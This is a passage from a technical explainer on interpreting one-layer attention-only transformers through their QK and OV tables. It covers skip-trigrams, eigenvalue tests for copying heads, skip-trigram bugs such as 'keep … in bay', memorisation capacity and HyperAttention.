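For a vocabulary of 50,000, a table with a separate entry for every triple would need 125 trillion entries, while a head's two tables have 5 billion. Using two smaller tables makes the head less flexible. In the example, any destination token that attends to "piano" raises "keys" twice as much as it raises "piano". The head can't raise "keys" more after one destination and "piano" more after another, so some of the combinations it boosts are mistakes. Several heads are less restricted, because each can attend to "piano" from different destinations and have its own OV row for it.

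### What becomes linear when the attention weights are fixed

Elhage and colleagues justify studying the two tables separately with a thought experiment. They imagine running the model once on a text, recording every attention weight, and then running it again with those weights frozen, whatever the tokens are. In the second run, the logits are a linear function of the one-hot token vectors, so they are a sum of separate contributions from each token.

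In the example, if we freeze the attention weights for "the piano the" and replace "piano" with "door", the head adds 0.787 × 4 = 3.15 to the logit of "handle". The probability of "handle" is then 0.58. The real model would recompute the attention weights. The score from "the" to "door" is 3, so the weight on "door" rises to 0.91, the head adds 3.64, and the probability of "handle" is 0.65. The frozen model is therefore exact for the original text but only approximate for the altered text.

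The gap can be much larger when tokens compete for attention. In the context "the door the piano the", "door" has a score of 3 and "piano" a score of 2, which gives them attention weights of 0.66 and 0.24. "Piano" adds 0.97 to the logit of "keys", less than a third of what it added before, even though neither table has changed. The probability of "keys" falls from 0.58 to 0.08. This is lower than the 0.13 it would have from the direct path alone, because "handle" and "door" have gained so much.

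Tokens that a head does not favor still take up some of its attention. If a head attends evenly to s tokens, each contributes only 1/s of its OV row. Zsámboki and colleagues studied the effect of this dilution in a task where a model must assign equal probability to every token that has not yet appeared and zero to those that have. An evenly attending head can do this if each attended token lowers its own logit relative to the others. They proved that if such a model separates the two groups of tokens by a margin of C at lengths 1 and 2, and meets a further condition on the balance between logits, it also separates them at every greater length s, but by a margin of only 2C/s.

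In the formula for u(c), this dependence enters through Z^h, which includes the whole context, while the numerator adds up terms for individual source tokens. *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (Viswanathan, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2026) proves that for an input of bits followed by a fixed query token, each head contributes exactly a ratio of two linear functions of the bits. Freezing the attention weights removes the dependence on the denominator. That dependence is central to the objection in the LessWrong post *One-layer transformers aren't equivalent to a set of skip-trigrams*.

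Researchers still freeze attention in much larger models. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) explain that their earlier diagrams of Claude 3.5 Haiku's computations froze attention, which sometimes hid the most important step. When the model completed "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", the diagram showed a strong link from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but not why the model had attended to that token. They now break each attention score into interactions between features, which are patterns of activity that represent recognisable properties of the text. They acknowledge that this explains the individual scores but not the competition between positions that turns scores into weights.

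Features have to replace tokens here because heads in later layers receive more than token embeddings. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a head in the same model that attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a", where an earlier head had written information about Zambia. A QK table of tokens could not reveal this. In a one-layer attention-only model, the table covers everything except position because every head works directly on the token embeddings.

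### Comparing scores between destination tokens

The largest entries in the example's QK table are in the row for "keys", but they don't affect where the head attends. If the context is "the piano keys", all three positions have a score of 4, so each gets a third of the attention, just as it would with a row of zeros. Only the differences within a row matter, as with logits. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) proves this for attention scores.

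This complicates the search for skip-trigrams. Elhage and colleagues often fix a source token and list the destination tokens with the highest QK scores for it, which means comparing entries from different rows. "Keys" would top the list for "piano", ahead of "the", although "the" attends to "piano" more selectively. Subtracting each row's average would fix this case, but the attention a score produces in real text also depends on which other tokens are usually in the context. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say there is no clearly right way to normalise the scores.

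The model's behaviour does not fully determine the OV table either. Since a head's attention weights sum to 1, adding r(c) to the entry for token c in every row raises c's logit by r(c) in every context. Subtracting r(c) from every entry for c in the direct path cancels the change, so either table can represent part of a token's overall frequency. Heads can also substitute for one another. Elhage and colleagues point out that a head may have a weight of zero for some pattern because another head already attends to the same token and implements that pattern.

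### Layer normalisation, position and biases

The models from 2021 apply layer normalisation before the attention layer and before the unembedding. Layer normalisation subtracts the average of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds a learned bias. Everything except the division is a fixed linear map plus a constant, so it can be folded into the neighbouring matrices.

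Each vector entering the attention layer depends only on its token, so Elhage and colleagues can account for the division by the standard deviation there by normalising every column of W_E once and using the result for the heads' tables. The direct path keeps the original embedding. Before the unembedding, the vector also contains the heads' outputs, and its standard deviation varies with the context. But at any one position the division scales the direct path and all the heads by the same factor, so their relative contributions stay the same. The tables therefore give the logits up to this factor and a constant bias for each output token. Batch normalisation, which uses fixed averages after training, would remove the varying factor, and they suggest trying it in future models.

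Without position information, the order of the earlier tokens would make no difference, and "piano the the" would lead to the same prediction as "the piano the". The 2021 models add a vector p_i of sine and cosine values for each position, but only immediately before computing queries and keys. The attention score then has four parts:

(x_i + p_i)^T W_QK (x_j + p_j) = x_i^T W_QK x_j + x_i^T W_QK p_j + p_i^T W_QK x_j + p_i^T W_QK p_j

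The QK table contains only the part of the attention score that involves two token vectors. The part with two position vectors lets a head attend more to tokens at a certain distance, such as one token back. Shifting a sinusoidal position vector by a fixed number of positions rotates it, and W_QK can include the rotation for that distance. The values contain no position information, so the OV table needs no correction.

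In attention-only models, the biases that Elhage and colleagues leave out mostly amount to biases on the logits. *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* (Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür, 2023) shows that the three biases inside a head have different effects. A key bias adds the same number to all scores for a given destination, so it has no effect. A value bias passes through the head unchanged because the attention weights sum to 1, and in a one-layer model it adds a constant to each logit. A query bias affects attention by raising or lowering a source token's score by the same amount for every destination.

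Namazifar and colleagues also tested this on RoBERTa-large, a language model with many layers. They replaced its biases with random numbers between −5 and 5 and measured its accuracy at classifying sentence sentiment. With random key biases, accuracy stayed at 96.4%. It fell to 70.1% with random query biases and to 49.1% with random value biases.

### Searching a table with 2.5 billion entries

At four bytes per entry, a single QK or OV table would take up 10 gigabytes. Researchers rarely need to store one, because a head of width 64 produces tables of rank at most 64. Each is the product of two thin matrices:

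OV^h = (W_U W_O^h)(W_V^h W_E)

QK^h = (W_Q^h W_E)^T (W_K^h W_E)

With a vocabulary of 50,000, the two factors have 3.2 million entries each, which together is about 0.26% of the number in the full table. Computing one source token's effects on all 50,000 output logits takes a single multiplication of a 64-number vector by one of these factors. To find the largest entries in the full table, a program can compute it in blocks and keep only the top few from each.

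The nonzero eigenvalues of the whole table can be calculated without computing any of its entries, because the product AB of a tall matrix A and a wide matrix B has the same nonzero eigenvalues as BA, which here is only 64 by 64. If BAv = λv, then AB(Av) = λ(Av), so Av is an eigenvector of the large table with the same eigenvalue. The *FactoredMatrix* class in TransformerLens, a widely used interpretability library, stores only the two factors and uses this identity. Forming the full product can take a lot of GPU memory, according to its documentation.

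This kind of shortcut does not work for every property. Reordering a product of matrices can change its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Elhage and colleagues later discovered that their software had reordered products in a similar way when calculating this norm. The error affected one diagram, about how heads in a two-layer model build on each other, and made these interactions look rarer than they were.

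### How far this counts as understanding

Even with efficient searches, the tables are too large to read through. Elhage and colleagues ask whether they "fully understand" one-layer attention-only models. They compare their understanding to that of someone looking at the weights of a giant linear regression, or at a large database they know how to query. The algorithm is no longer a mystery and every parameter relates to particular tokens, but nobody could keep the whole model in their head without some way of summarising it.

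As in regression, weights on correlated inputs are hard to interpret, since heads can share or duplicate work. The comparison slightly overstates the similarity, because the effect of an OV entry depends on how much attention its source token gets, while a regression coefficient has the same effect whatever the other inputs are. Elhage and colleagues allow for this when they describe a single attention layer as "mostly" a generalised linear model.

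## What the weights of trained one-layer models contain

Most attention heads in Anthropic's one-layer models copy tokens, meaning that they attend to an earlier token and make it more likely to come next. Elhage and colleagues found this by searching the QK and OV tables for their largest entries, and they got the same result from a test based on eigenvalues. A few heads attend mainly by position, and the tables also contain many skip-trigrams that don't involve copying.

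### Choosing which entries to look at

Elhage and colleagues used one larger variant besides the usual models with 12 heads of width 64. It had 32 heads of width 128, so its vectors were 4,096 numbers long. Even the smaller models' tables are too large to read in full, so they looked only at the most extreme entries. For a given source token, they listed the destination tokens with the highest QK entries and the output tokens with the highest OV entries. Combining any destination from the first list with any output from the second gives a skip-trigram that the head boosts.

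"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" describes its examples as a curated tour. The source tokens were chosen because they showed something interesting, but the destination and output tokens are the top entries for each source token, except where an ellipsis marks a gap. The examples are therefore good evidence of how a head treats those source tokens, but weaker evidence for the rest of the vocabulary. The paper also provides the largest entries of several models without any such selection.

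The size of an entry is also a poor measure of how much it matters in practice. A skip-trigram that applies once in a million tokens can have a larger entry than one that applies on every page, and lists of top entries don't show how much either lowers the loss.

### Copying

A copying head depends on both its OV and QK tables. Through the OV table, each source token raises its own logit and, to a lesser extent, those of similar tokens. Through the QK table, each destination token attends to the earlier tokens that could plausibly follow it.

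Suppose a recipe has already mentioned butter and onions. A copying head attends mostly to "butter" when the current token is "melted" and mostly to "onions" when it is "chopped", and it raises the logit of the word it attends to most. A head that attended evenly to the whole recipe would raise the logits of both words everywhere, even where neither makes sense.

The QK entries of a copying head therefore resemble bigram statistics, with high scores where the source token often follows the destination token. Unlike a bigram table, the head also takes into account whether the word has already occurred in the text. For example, an unusual name is very unlikely to follow "said" in general, but once a story has used the name, it is quite likely to come up again.

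Elhage and colleagues regard this copying as a very primitive form of in-context learning, a language model's ability to adapt to the text it is given. It depends on statistics learned in training about which tokens can follow which. When a text repeats a sequence of random tokens, these statistics don't help a copying head decide which token to copy. The induction heads of two-layer models can continue such a sequence because they look up what followed the current token last time.

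### How the tokeniser shapes the skip-trigrams

Many of the skip-trigrams make sense only to someone who knows how the tokeniser divides text. Four of the examples from Elhage and colleagues are:

| Source | Destination | Output | What the model is writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| "lambda" | dollar sign and backslash | "lambda" | The Greek letter λ in a LaTeX formula |
| "nbsp" | closing angle bracket and ampersand | "nbsp" | A non-breaking space in HTML |
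| " Ralph" | "R" | "alph" | The name Ralph without a space before it |
| "Israel" | "K" | "nes" | The Knesset, Israel's parliament |

The first two examples are ordinary copying. In LaTeX, a typesetting language, a dollar sign opens a formula and a backslash begins a command. The tokeniser separates the backslash from the letters after it, so the token after a backslash is part of a command. Hundreds of commands are possible, but an earlier "lambda" makes the lambda command much more likely. HTML escape codes, which begin with an ampersand, work in the same way.

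The third case arises because " Ralph" is a single token only when it includes the preceding space. Without the space, for example at the start of a paragraph or after an opening quotation mark, the name splits into "R" and "alph". The split form is rarer, and tokenisers are not optimised for it. A head that only raised the logit of the attended token would not help, because " Ralph" can't complete a word that has already begun with "R". Some heads partly specialise in this problem. From "R", they attend to earlier words that could be the complete name and raise the logit of "alph".

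This comes close to what an induction head does, as Elhage and colleagues point out. The head finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and predicts the same continuation. One layer is enough because the single token " Ralph" contains both the part to match and the part to predict. An induction head has to find them in two neighbouring tokens, which requires information from an earlier layer. The one-layer version also needs separate entries for every name, whereas an induction head can continue sequences that did not appear in training.

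Heads can also use indentation in code. The tokeniser merges runs of spaces and tabs, so a single token can show how far a line is indented. A head that attends to that token can adjust its predictions to the depth of the surrounding block.

The skip-trigram "Israel … K → nes" involves no copying, and a reader who doesn't know the word "Knesset" would probably dismiss it as noise. Elhage and colleagues suggest typing puzzling skip-trigrams into a search engine and reading the autocomplete suggestions. This works well for names and set phrases, but it makes it easy to find an explanation for an entry that has no real function. Counting how often the pattern occurs in the training data would be a stricter check.

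### Heads that attend by position

The one-layer models tend to have a few heads whose attention depends mainly on position. Elhage and colleagues show one that attends to either the current token or the previous one.

The two cases affect the logits differently. Attention to the current token adds to the bigram statistics. Attention to the previous token a, with weight α, gives the next token c a logit of roughly

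T(b→c) + α OV(a→c)

where b is the current token. This lets the model approximate ordinary trigrams. For example, after the token "'s", a bigram table has to make the same prediction in "let's" and "it's". A head that attends to the previous token can raise "go" after "let" and "a" after "it". But the formula adds one effect for each token, so it cannot represent a continuation that depends on the particular combination of the two.

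A QK table built from tokens alone can't show attention that depends on position. The LessWrong tutorial *explaining the transformer circuits framework by example* illustrates this using one-layer attention-only models that output the largest of two to six integers between 0 and 63. Each model's only head attends to the largest number and copies it. In the OV table, each number raises its own logit the most, producing a bright diagonal. But the QK table for sequences of two numbers looked meaningless until the position vectors were added to the embeddings. It then showed the expected pattern, with larger numbers receiving more attention.

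*Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) uses "copy head" for a head that attends to the previous token, because such a head copies information forward by one position. Elhage and colleagues instead use "copying head" for a head whose OV table raises the attended token's own logit, wherever that token is.

### An eigenvalue test for copying

Reading through top entries is slow and leaves room for wishful interpretation, so Elhage and colleagues looked for a number that would summarise a whole OV table. They used its eigenvalues. A vector v is an eigenvector of a matrix M if multiplying by M only rescales it:

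M v = λ v

Here λ is the eigenvalue and v is the eigenvector, which for an OV table assigns a weight to every token in the vocabulary. If λ is positive, attending to this mixture of tokens raises the logits of the same mixture. The mixture might be as narrow as one word with and without a capital letter or a space, or as broad as all plural words. Eigenvectors usually have both positive and negative entries, so they are better understood as two opposing groups of tokens. If the groups were singular and plural words, for instance, attending to a singular word would raise the logits of other singular words and lower those of plural ones.

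A negative eigenvalue means a mixture of tokens lowers its own logits. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs and describe a rotation in which one mixture affects the logits of a different one. A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, and many complex ones. Elhage and colleagues found the same distribution in OV tables computed from randomly initialised weights. Mostly positive eigenvalues in a trained model are therefore unlikely to arise by chance.

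Because reordering the product preserves the nonzero eigenvalues, researchers only have to compute those of the 64-by-64 matrix

W_V^h (W_E W_U) W_O^h

All heads share the product in brackets, so a program has to compute it only once. The width of the value vectors limits the rank of the OV table. *Paying Attention to Facts* (2025), which studies how much a single attention layer can memorise, allows this width to differ from that of the queries and keys. The value width has more influence than the query and key width on how much the layer can store.

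The LessWrong tutorial gives a formula that combines the eigenvalues into one score:

score = Σ_i λ_i / Σ_i |λ_i|

The score is 1 if all nonzero eigenvalues are positive real numbers, −1 if they are all negative, and close to 0 for a large random matrix. The imaginary parts of complex pairs cancel in the numerator but add to the denominator, so rotation moves the score towards zero.

Elhage and colleagues plotted a histogram of their eigenvalue statistic for the heads of a one-layer model and concluded that 10 of the 12 were copying to a significant degree. This agreed with their impression from reading the entries. The agreement matters because reading the top entries covers only a tiny part of each table, while the eigenvalues depend on the whole table but give no examples.

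### Tables that mislead the test

Positive eigenvalues do not prove that a head copies every token. Elhage and colleagues warn that a table can have only positive eigenvalues even though some tokens lower their own logits. This is possible because eigenvectors need not be at right angles to one another. Tables for a vocabulary of just two tokens, A and B, are enough to show the problem:

| Head | Attending to A adds | Attending to B adds | Eigenvalues | Score |
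|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A +4, B −3 | A +2, B −1 | 1 and 2 | 1 |
| 2 | A −1, B 0 | A 0, B −1 | −1 and −1 | −1 |
| 3 | A +1, B +2 | A +2, B +1 | 3 and −1 | 0.5 |

Head 1 has a perfect score, but it copies only A. When it attends to B, it lowers B and raises A.

Heads 2 and 3 make the same predictions because their tables differ only by a constant 2 in every cell, which doesn't change the softmax output. Both heads make the attended token less likely, yet one has a positive score. Subtracting the average from each source token's OV entries before computing the eigenvalues removes this ambiguity. In a head with 64 nonzero eigenvalues, such a shift would affect the score less unless it were very large.

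A head can also get a perfect score when copying is not its main effect. In the earlier example with five tokens, all the entries below the diagonal of the OV table are zero, so its eigenvalues are the diagonal entries 0, 2, 2, 2 and 2. The head scores 1 even though "piano" raises "keys" more than it raises itself, and it would still score 1 if "piano" raised "keys" by 400. The 10 heads out of 12 classed as copying could therefore contain a great many other skip-trigrams. The test may also miss some copying that people would recognise, since the entry from " Ralph" to "alph" is off the diagonal.

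### Other measures of copying

The simplest alternative is to look at the diagonal of the OV table, where each entry is a token's effect on its own logit. Elhage and colleagues found that these entries were mostly positive. The diagonal is closely related to the eigenvalue test, because for any square matrix

Σ_i λ_i = trace = sum of the diagonal entries

The score is positive exactly when tokens raise their own logits on average, which is why Elhage and colleagues describe such matrices as "copying on average". The average gives every token in the vocabulary the same weight, so a head could copy thousands of rare word fragments, fail to copy the few hundred most common words, and still have a positive score.

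Another measure is how often a token raises its own logit more than any other token's. A looser version requires only that the token's own logit be among the k most increased, which allows for variants with a capital or a space. Adding a constant to a source token's entries does not change their order, so this measure would treat heads 2 and 3 alike. It also describes the piano example more accurately, since only "keys" and "handle" raise their own logits the most, while "piano" and "door" rank second in their own rows.

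*Copy Suppression* (2023) applied the same idea in reverse to a head in GPT-2 Small that lowers the logit of the attended token. For 84.70% of tokens in the vocabulary, the token's own logit was among the ten that the head lowered most. On real text, when the head attended strongly to a token, that token was among the ten most suppressed in 78.24% of cases.

In the models that Elhage and colleagues examined, the diagonal, the ranks and the eigenvalues all indicated copying, but they consider none of these measures a fully reliable definition. Copying is hard to define partly because it has no sharp boundary. In slightly larger models, they often found heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words without copying any particular token. This helps the model choose pronouns and verb forms.

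### Later readings of small models

Later researchers have applied these methods to other small transformers, mostly with artificial data or a changed architecture. These studies offer only indirect support for the findings on ordinary text, but they make some of the methods easier to check.

Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained one-layer attention-only models on three-name sequences in which one name appears twice and another once. The model has to output the name that appears once. The vocabulary has eight tokens, so each token-by-token table has only 64 entries, and readers can examine all of them instead of relying on a selection.

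A model with two heads solved the task perfectly. The first was a copying head, judging by the eigenvalues of its OV table. In the second head, half of the eigenvalues were positive and half were complex with negative real parts, which Adhikari interprets as a mixture of copying one name and subtracting the other. The first head was also positional: it attended to the positions of the first two names, and its attention pattern hardly changed when Adhikari replaced all the name embeddings with their average. A head can therefore be both positional and copying, since "positional" describes where it attends and "copying" describes what it does with the token there. Some of the 10 copying heads in Anthropic's model could also be positional.

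Adhikari also applied the score to the QK tables and obtained −0.06 for the first head and −0.65 for the second. He takes the second result as a sign that the second head suppresses attention. This inference is less secure because adding a constant to a row of a QK table changes the eigenvalues but not the attention weights, and because the table leaves out the position vectors that both heads rely on.

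An artificial language allows researchers to compare the weights with rules they wrote themselves. The project proposal *Ambitious Mech Interp w/ Tensor-transformers on toy languages [Project Proposal]* describes a language in which, for example, "alice" is followed by "sees" 70% of the time, "helps" 20% and "finds" 10%. The table from embedding to unembedding showed these bigram statistics. The language also had four rules with a gap, such as "beach … big → at" and "garden … old → and". Two of them appeared as clear positive entries in the QK table. The other two had negative entries, which a search for the largest values would have missed. These two rules still raised the right output because their OV entries were also negative, and the product of two negatives is positive. This requires attention that allows negative weights, as this model's does. Softmax weights are always positive, so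 a negative OV entry always lowers a logit in the models from 2021.

### Speech verbs and quotation marks

Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024), in *Weight-based Decomposition*, read skip-trigrams from a one-layer model with an MLP as well as attention. They trained it on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The model had 8 heads of width 128, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and about 22 million parameters. They designed the tokeniser to be easy to interpret. It converts everything to lower case, separates all punctuation and leaves out spaces, so a word like "Ralph" no longer has two forms.

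Their MLP layer is bilinear. It multiplies the input by two matrices and then multiplies the two results together, number by number, without any other nonlinear function. Its effect on the logit of an output token c is therefore a sum of products of pairs of inputs, which a symmetric matrix Q_c can describe:

x^T Q_c x

The vector x contains the embedding e_b of the current token and, if a head attends to an earlier token a with weight α, also α W_OV e_a. Expanding the product gives a term for the two tokens together:

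2α (W_OV e_a)^T Q_c e_b

For each head, this provides one weight for every combination of a, b and c. Pearce and his co-authors chose the quotation mark as the output token and listed the largest weights. In one head, 99 of the top 100 belonged to a verb of speaking followed by a comma or a colon, as in "said," before a quotation. Another head responded to an earlier quotation mark followed by punctuation, which is where a quotation often ends. The strongest weights in each were:

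| First head | Weight | Second head | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| saying … comma | 3.79 | quotation mark … comma | 18.67 |
| shouts … comma | 3.76 | quotation mark … exclamation mark | 15.27 |
| say … comma | 3.69 | quotation mark … colon | 14.89 |
| says … comma | 3.64 | quotation mark … question mark | 13.18 |

This is stronger evidence than a few striking examples, because almost the entire top 100 follows one rule. But the chosen output token has an unusually simple use. In these stories, quotation marks only open or close speech, and the tokeniser gives both kinds the same token. The second head can't fully separate opening marks from closing ones, and it also makes a new quotation more likely after an earlier one. Tokenisation also affects the first head's list, which includes the fragment "##laimed", presumably from words like "proclaimed".

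In the same model, the direct path and the MLP layer both held bigram statistics. The clearest bigrams were in the direct path, where the top entries in a narrower version of the model included "each other" and "thank you". The MLP layer contributed more for tokens with several sensible continuations, such as "pre", which can begin "precisely", "prepare" or "prefer".

The MLP layer may also correct skip-trigrams. For the output "swim", Pearce and his co-authors found a strong negative component that responded to earlier words related to swimming. They suspect it cancels predictions made by the attention heads so that the MLP layer can replace them with ones that use more of the context. If so, a large skip-trigram entry in a model with MLP layers may have little effect on the final prediction.

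Within the limits of its width, the bilinear layer can give each combination of three tokens its own weight, which a single head in an attention-only model can't do. A head that learns "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" therefore also boosts "keep … in bay".

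## Word combinations that a single head gets wrong

Elhage and colleagues call unwanted boosts such as "keep … in bay" skip-trigram bugs, and often saw them in the weights of their one-layer models. These bugs arise because the QK and OV tables are separate. Other parts of the model can make up for many of them.

### Why the errors come in pairs

The wanted combinations "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" have the same source token as the unwanted "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Let α_in be the head's attention from "in" to "keep", and α_at its attention from "at" to "keep". The head then adds these amounts to the logits:

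| | mind | bay |
|---|---|---|
| keep … in | α_in OV(keep→mind) | α_in OV(keep→bay) |
| keep … at | α_at OV(keep→mind) | α_at OV(keep→bay) |

The destination token affects only the first factor and the output token only the second. Attention weights are never negative, so boosting "in mind" and "at bay" requires all four factors to be positive, and the other two products are then positive as well. Their sizes are also linked:

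boost(in mind) × boost(at bay) = boost(in bay) × boost(at mind)

If both wanted boosts are 4, the unwanted ones multiply to 16. They could be 4 and 4, or 2 and 8, but they can't both be below 4.

Adjusting the head doesn't solve the problem. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2025), in *A Theoretical Study of (Hyper) Self-Attention through the Lens of Interactions*, point out two ways to strengthen "keep … in mind". Increasing attention from "in" to "keep" also strengthens "keep … in bay", while shifting the OV row for "keep" further towards "mind" weakens "keep … at bay". A second head with its own OV row for "keep" would help, but a model with 12 heads doesn't have enough heads to use two for every such conflict.

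### Names split into pieces

Elhage and colleagues give two other examples. One involves QCanvas, a class in the Qt programming library that works with pixmaps (images stored as grids of pixels). The other links "Lloyd" to "Catherine", probably because of the actress Catherine Lloyd Burns.

Both examples depend on how the tokeniser splits names. Suppose it splits "Lloyd" into "L" and "loyd", and "Catherine" into "C" and "atherine", when no space precedes them. A head that attends from both initials to an earlier " Lloyd" and boosts both endings will also boost "Cloyd" and "Latherine". Splitting "Pixmap" after the P and "QCanvas" after the Q likewise leads a head to boost "PCanvas" and "Qixmap". If each name were a single token, a head could not attach an ending to the wrong initial. The "keep" example consists of whole words, so it could still occur if the tokeniser never split common words.

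Elhage and colleagues say they picked these examples partly because they are interesting, but that such errors are very common in the tables. They found the examples by looking at individual heads, so the examples show that a head boosts the wrong combinations, but not that the whole model would ever write "Cloyd".

### How the direct path can offset an error

The direct path adds a logit that depends on the current token and the next one, a combination that the head's tables don't include. In the following example, "in" and "at" each give 80% of their attention to "keep", and the rest goes to tokens that have no effect. The OV entries from "keep" to "mind" and from "keep" to "bay" are both 5, so the head adds 0.8 × 5 = 4 to the logits of both "mind" and "bay", whether the current token is "in" or "at". A third token, "the", stands for all other continuations and has a logit of 4.

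The first column of probabilities below uses a direct path that gives both "mind" and "bay" a logit of 0. The last two columns use a direct path that reflects ordinary bigram statistics, in which "in bay" and "at mind" are rarer than "in mind" and "at bay".

| Combination | Head | Probability, direct path 0 | Bigram logit | Probability | Probability without the head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| keep … in mind | 4 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.018 |
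| keep … in bay | 4 | 0.33 | −4 | 0.009 | 0.0003 |
| keep … at bay | 4 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.018 |
| keep … at mind | 4 | 0.33 | −4 | 0.009 | 0.0003 |

Without the direct path, the model gives the wrong word as much probability as the right one. If the next word is actually "mind" or "the", the unwanted boost to "bay" raises the loss by 0.40. With the direct path's bigram logits, the boost raises the loss by only 0.009. The head still makes "in bay" almost 28 times as likely, but its probability remains small.

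Elhage and colleagues suspect that the head's benefits to the model outweigh such errors. The example supports this even when the direct path does not help. If "keep … in" is followed by either "mind" or "the", the head lowers the average loss as long as "mind" comes next more than about 27% of the time.

The repair needs no special training, because the direct path learns bigram statistics anyway. It works best for combinations that are wrong in almost any text, such as "C" followed by "loyd". It works less well for "in bay", which is correct in texts about loading bays or parking, because the direct path has only one entry for that pair, regardless of the earlier text.

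### When only two continuations compete

A head can also vary how strongly it attends to the source. Suppose that only "mind" and "bay" can come next, so the prediction depends only on the difference between their logits. The text contains one relevant source a, and the rest of the attention goes to a start-of-text marker whose OV row is all zeros. For the current token b, the difference is then

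u(mind) − u(bay) = D(b) + α(b, a) w(a)

D(b) = T(b→mind) − T(b→bay)

w(a) = OV(a→mind) − OV(a→bay)

For a hard test, add a second source, "park", that needs the opposite pattern, with "bay" after "in" and "mind" after "at". One head can still get all four cases right if D is −6 for both destinations and w is 12 for both sources:

| Context | Attention to the source | Direct path | Head | Difference | Prediction |
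|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| keep … in | 0.83 | −6 | 10 | 4 | mind |
| keep … at | 0.17 | −6 | 2 | −4 | bay |
| park … in | 0.17 | −6 | 2 | −4 | bay |
| park … at | 0.83 | −6 | 10 | 4 | mind |

Each prediction has a probability of 0.98. The same method works for any number of sources and destinations and any target differences, provided the vectors are wide enough. If each D(b) is lower than all the targets for that destination, and every source has the same large w, the attention weight (target − D(b)) / w lies between 0 and 1. The QK table has a separate entry for every pair of source and destination, so each weight can be set independently.

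This solution would mislead anyone looking for skip-trigrams in the tables. The OV row for "keep" favours "mind", and nothing in the head favours "bay". The model predicts "keep … at bay" because the head attends to "keep" so weakly that its output doesn't outweigh the direct path.

The method also has a drawback when neither source is present. The difference is then just D(b), so the model predicts "bay" after every "in" and every "at". If the direct path must also make sensible predictions in those texts, D(b) can no longer be chosen freely. Each source can then shift the balance in only one direction, whichever destination follows. Adding a second head that shifts it in the opposite direction restores full control.

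### Too many combinations for the tables

Under the same assumptions as before, a model needs K heads to produce every possible pattern over K continuations. For each source and destination, every additional continuation adds another logit difference to get right, but a head has only one attention weight for that pair. That weight sets how far the head moves the logits, and the source's OV row fixes the direction. Each of the K heads could, for example, boost one continuation and attend to the source only from the destinations where that continuation is right. Covering a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would take 50,000 heads.

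Counting entries leads to a similar conclusion. A vocabulary of V = 50,000 tokens allows V³ skip-trigrams, about 2,000 times the number of table entries in 12 heads with 2V² entries each. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* suggests that when a model has more skip-trigrams for one source than it has heads, it may spread them across several heads.

The tables' capacity is much lower than their number of entries suggests, because they have low rank. Even storing just one arbitrary next token for each of the 2.5 billion pairs of source and destination would take about 39 billion bits, while 79 million parameters at 32 bits each contain 2.5 billion bits.

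Dana, Pydi and Chevaleyre (2024), in *Memorization in Attention-only Transformers*, studied how many such associations one attention layer can store. An association counts as stored if the correct next token has the highest logit. For H heads of width d_h in a model of width d, they proved that some choice of weights stores at least

H d_h + d

associations. Their proof collects the heads' value vectors and the current token's vector into one list of numbers for each input sequence. With suitable attention weights, these lists are linearly independent, and solving a system of linear equations then gives output matrices that produce the right prediction for every sequence. For 12 heads of width 64 and d = 768, the formula guarantees 1,536 associations.

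Trained models did better than this guarantee. Dana and colleagues trained models of width 10 on all 2,500 possible pairs from a 50-token vocabulary, each with one correct next token. Accuracy grew linearly with the number of heads, but faster than the formula predicts. With 20 heads, it grew with the square of the head width. They think this is because wider heads can form more varied attention patterns, which fits the earlier example, where the result depended mostly on differences in attention.

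Natural language is much more regular than these tasks, so a model can do well without storing every combination separately. But because of the limit, the direct path and a few heads can't correct every conflict.

### Attention to pairs of tokens

Ustaomeroglu and Qu propose changing the attention mechanism itself. In the three-way version of their HyperAttention, a head scores pairs of tokens j and k instead of single tokens:

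s_ijk = Σ_r Q_ir K_jr K′_kr

Here i is the current position, and r runs over the entries of the query and the two keys. A softmax over all pairs turns the scores into weights, and the value also depends on both tokens in the pair.

Their example is "keep the deadline in". The pair "keep" and "deadline" can boost "mind" without also raising "bay" whenever "keep" is followed by "in". This relies on an extra context word, so it doesn't help when there isn't one. However, their definition also allows the current token to be one of the pair. The pair "keep" and "in" could then have a value that boosts "mind", and "keep" and "at" a value that boosts "bay", which would remove the original error directly.

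The main drawback is that computation grows with the cube of the text's length instead of the square, so a text of 2,048 tokens requires roughly 2,048 times as much. Ustaomeroglu and Qu describe an approximation whose computation grows only in proportion to the length, but its accuracy guarantee requires the entries of the queries and keys to be small. They build the three-way scores from ordinary matrices, so the number of parameters hardly changes. This again restricts the rank, so the new heads can't store every combination independently either.

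One experiment compared one-layer models with a single attention head and MLP layers on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, using windows of 256 tokens. Perplexity was 62.28 with ordinary attention and 51.26 with three-way HyperAttention, a fall in loss of 0.19. A version with separate key and value matrices for the two tokens reached 48.50, a fall of 0.25 from ordinary attention.

This is a large improvement for models with similar numbers of parameters, but HyperAttention also used much more computation. The experiment doesn't measure how much of the gain came from fixing skip-trigram bugs, since looking at pairs of tokens helps with many other things. Ustaomeroglu and Qu recommend using HyperAttention heads alongside ordinary ones.

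### What makes an entry a bug

In the first numerical example, the head adds 4 to the logit in all four cases, and its tables don't mark "in mind" as right or "in bay" as wrong. Elhage and colleagues made that distinction using their knowledge of English and programming. In a warehouse manual, "keep the pallets in bay 4" would be correct, and a programmer could name a class PCanvas.

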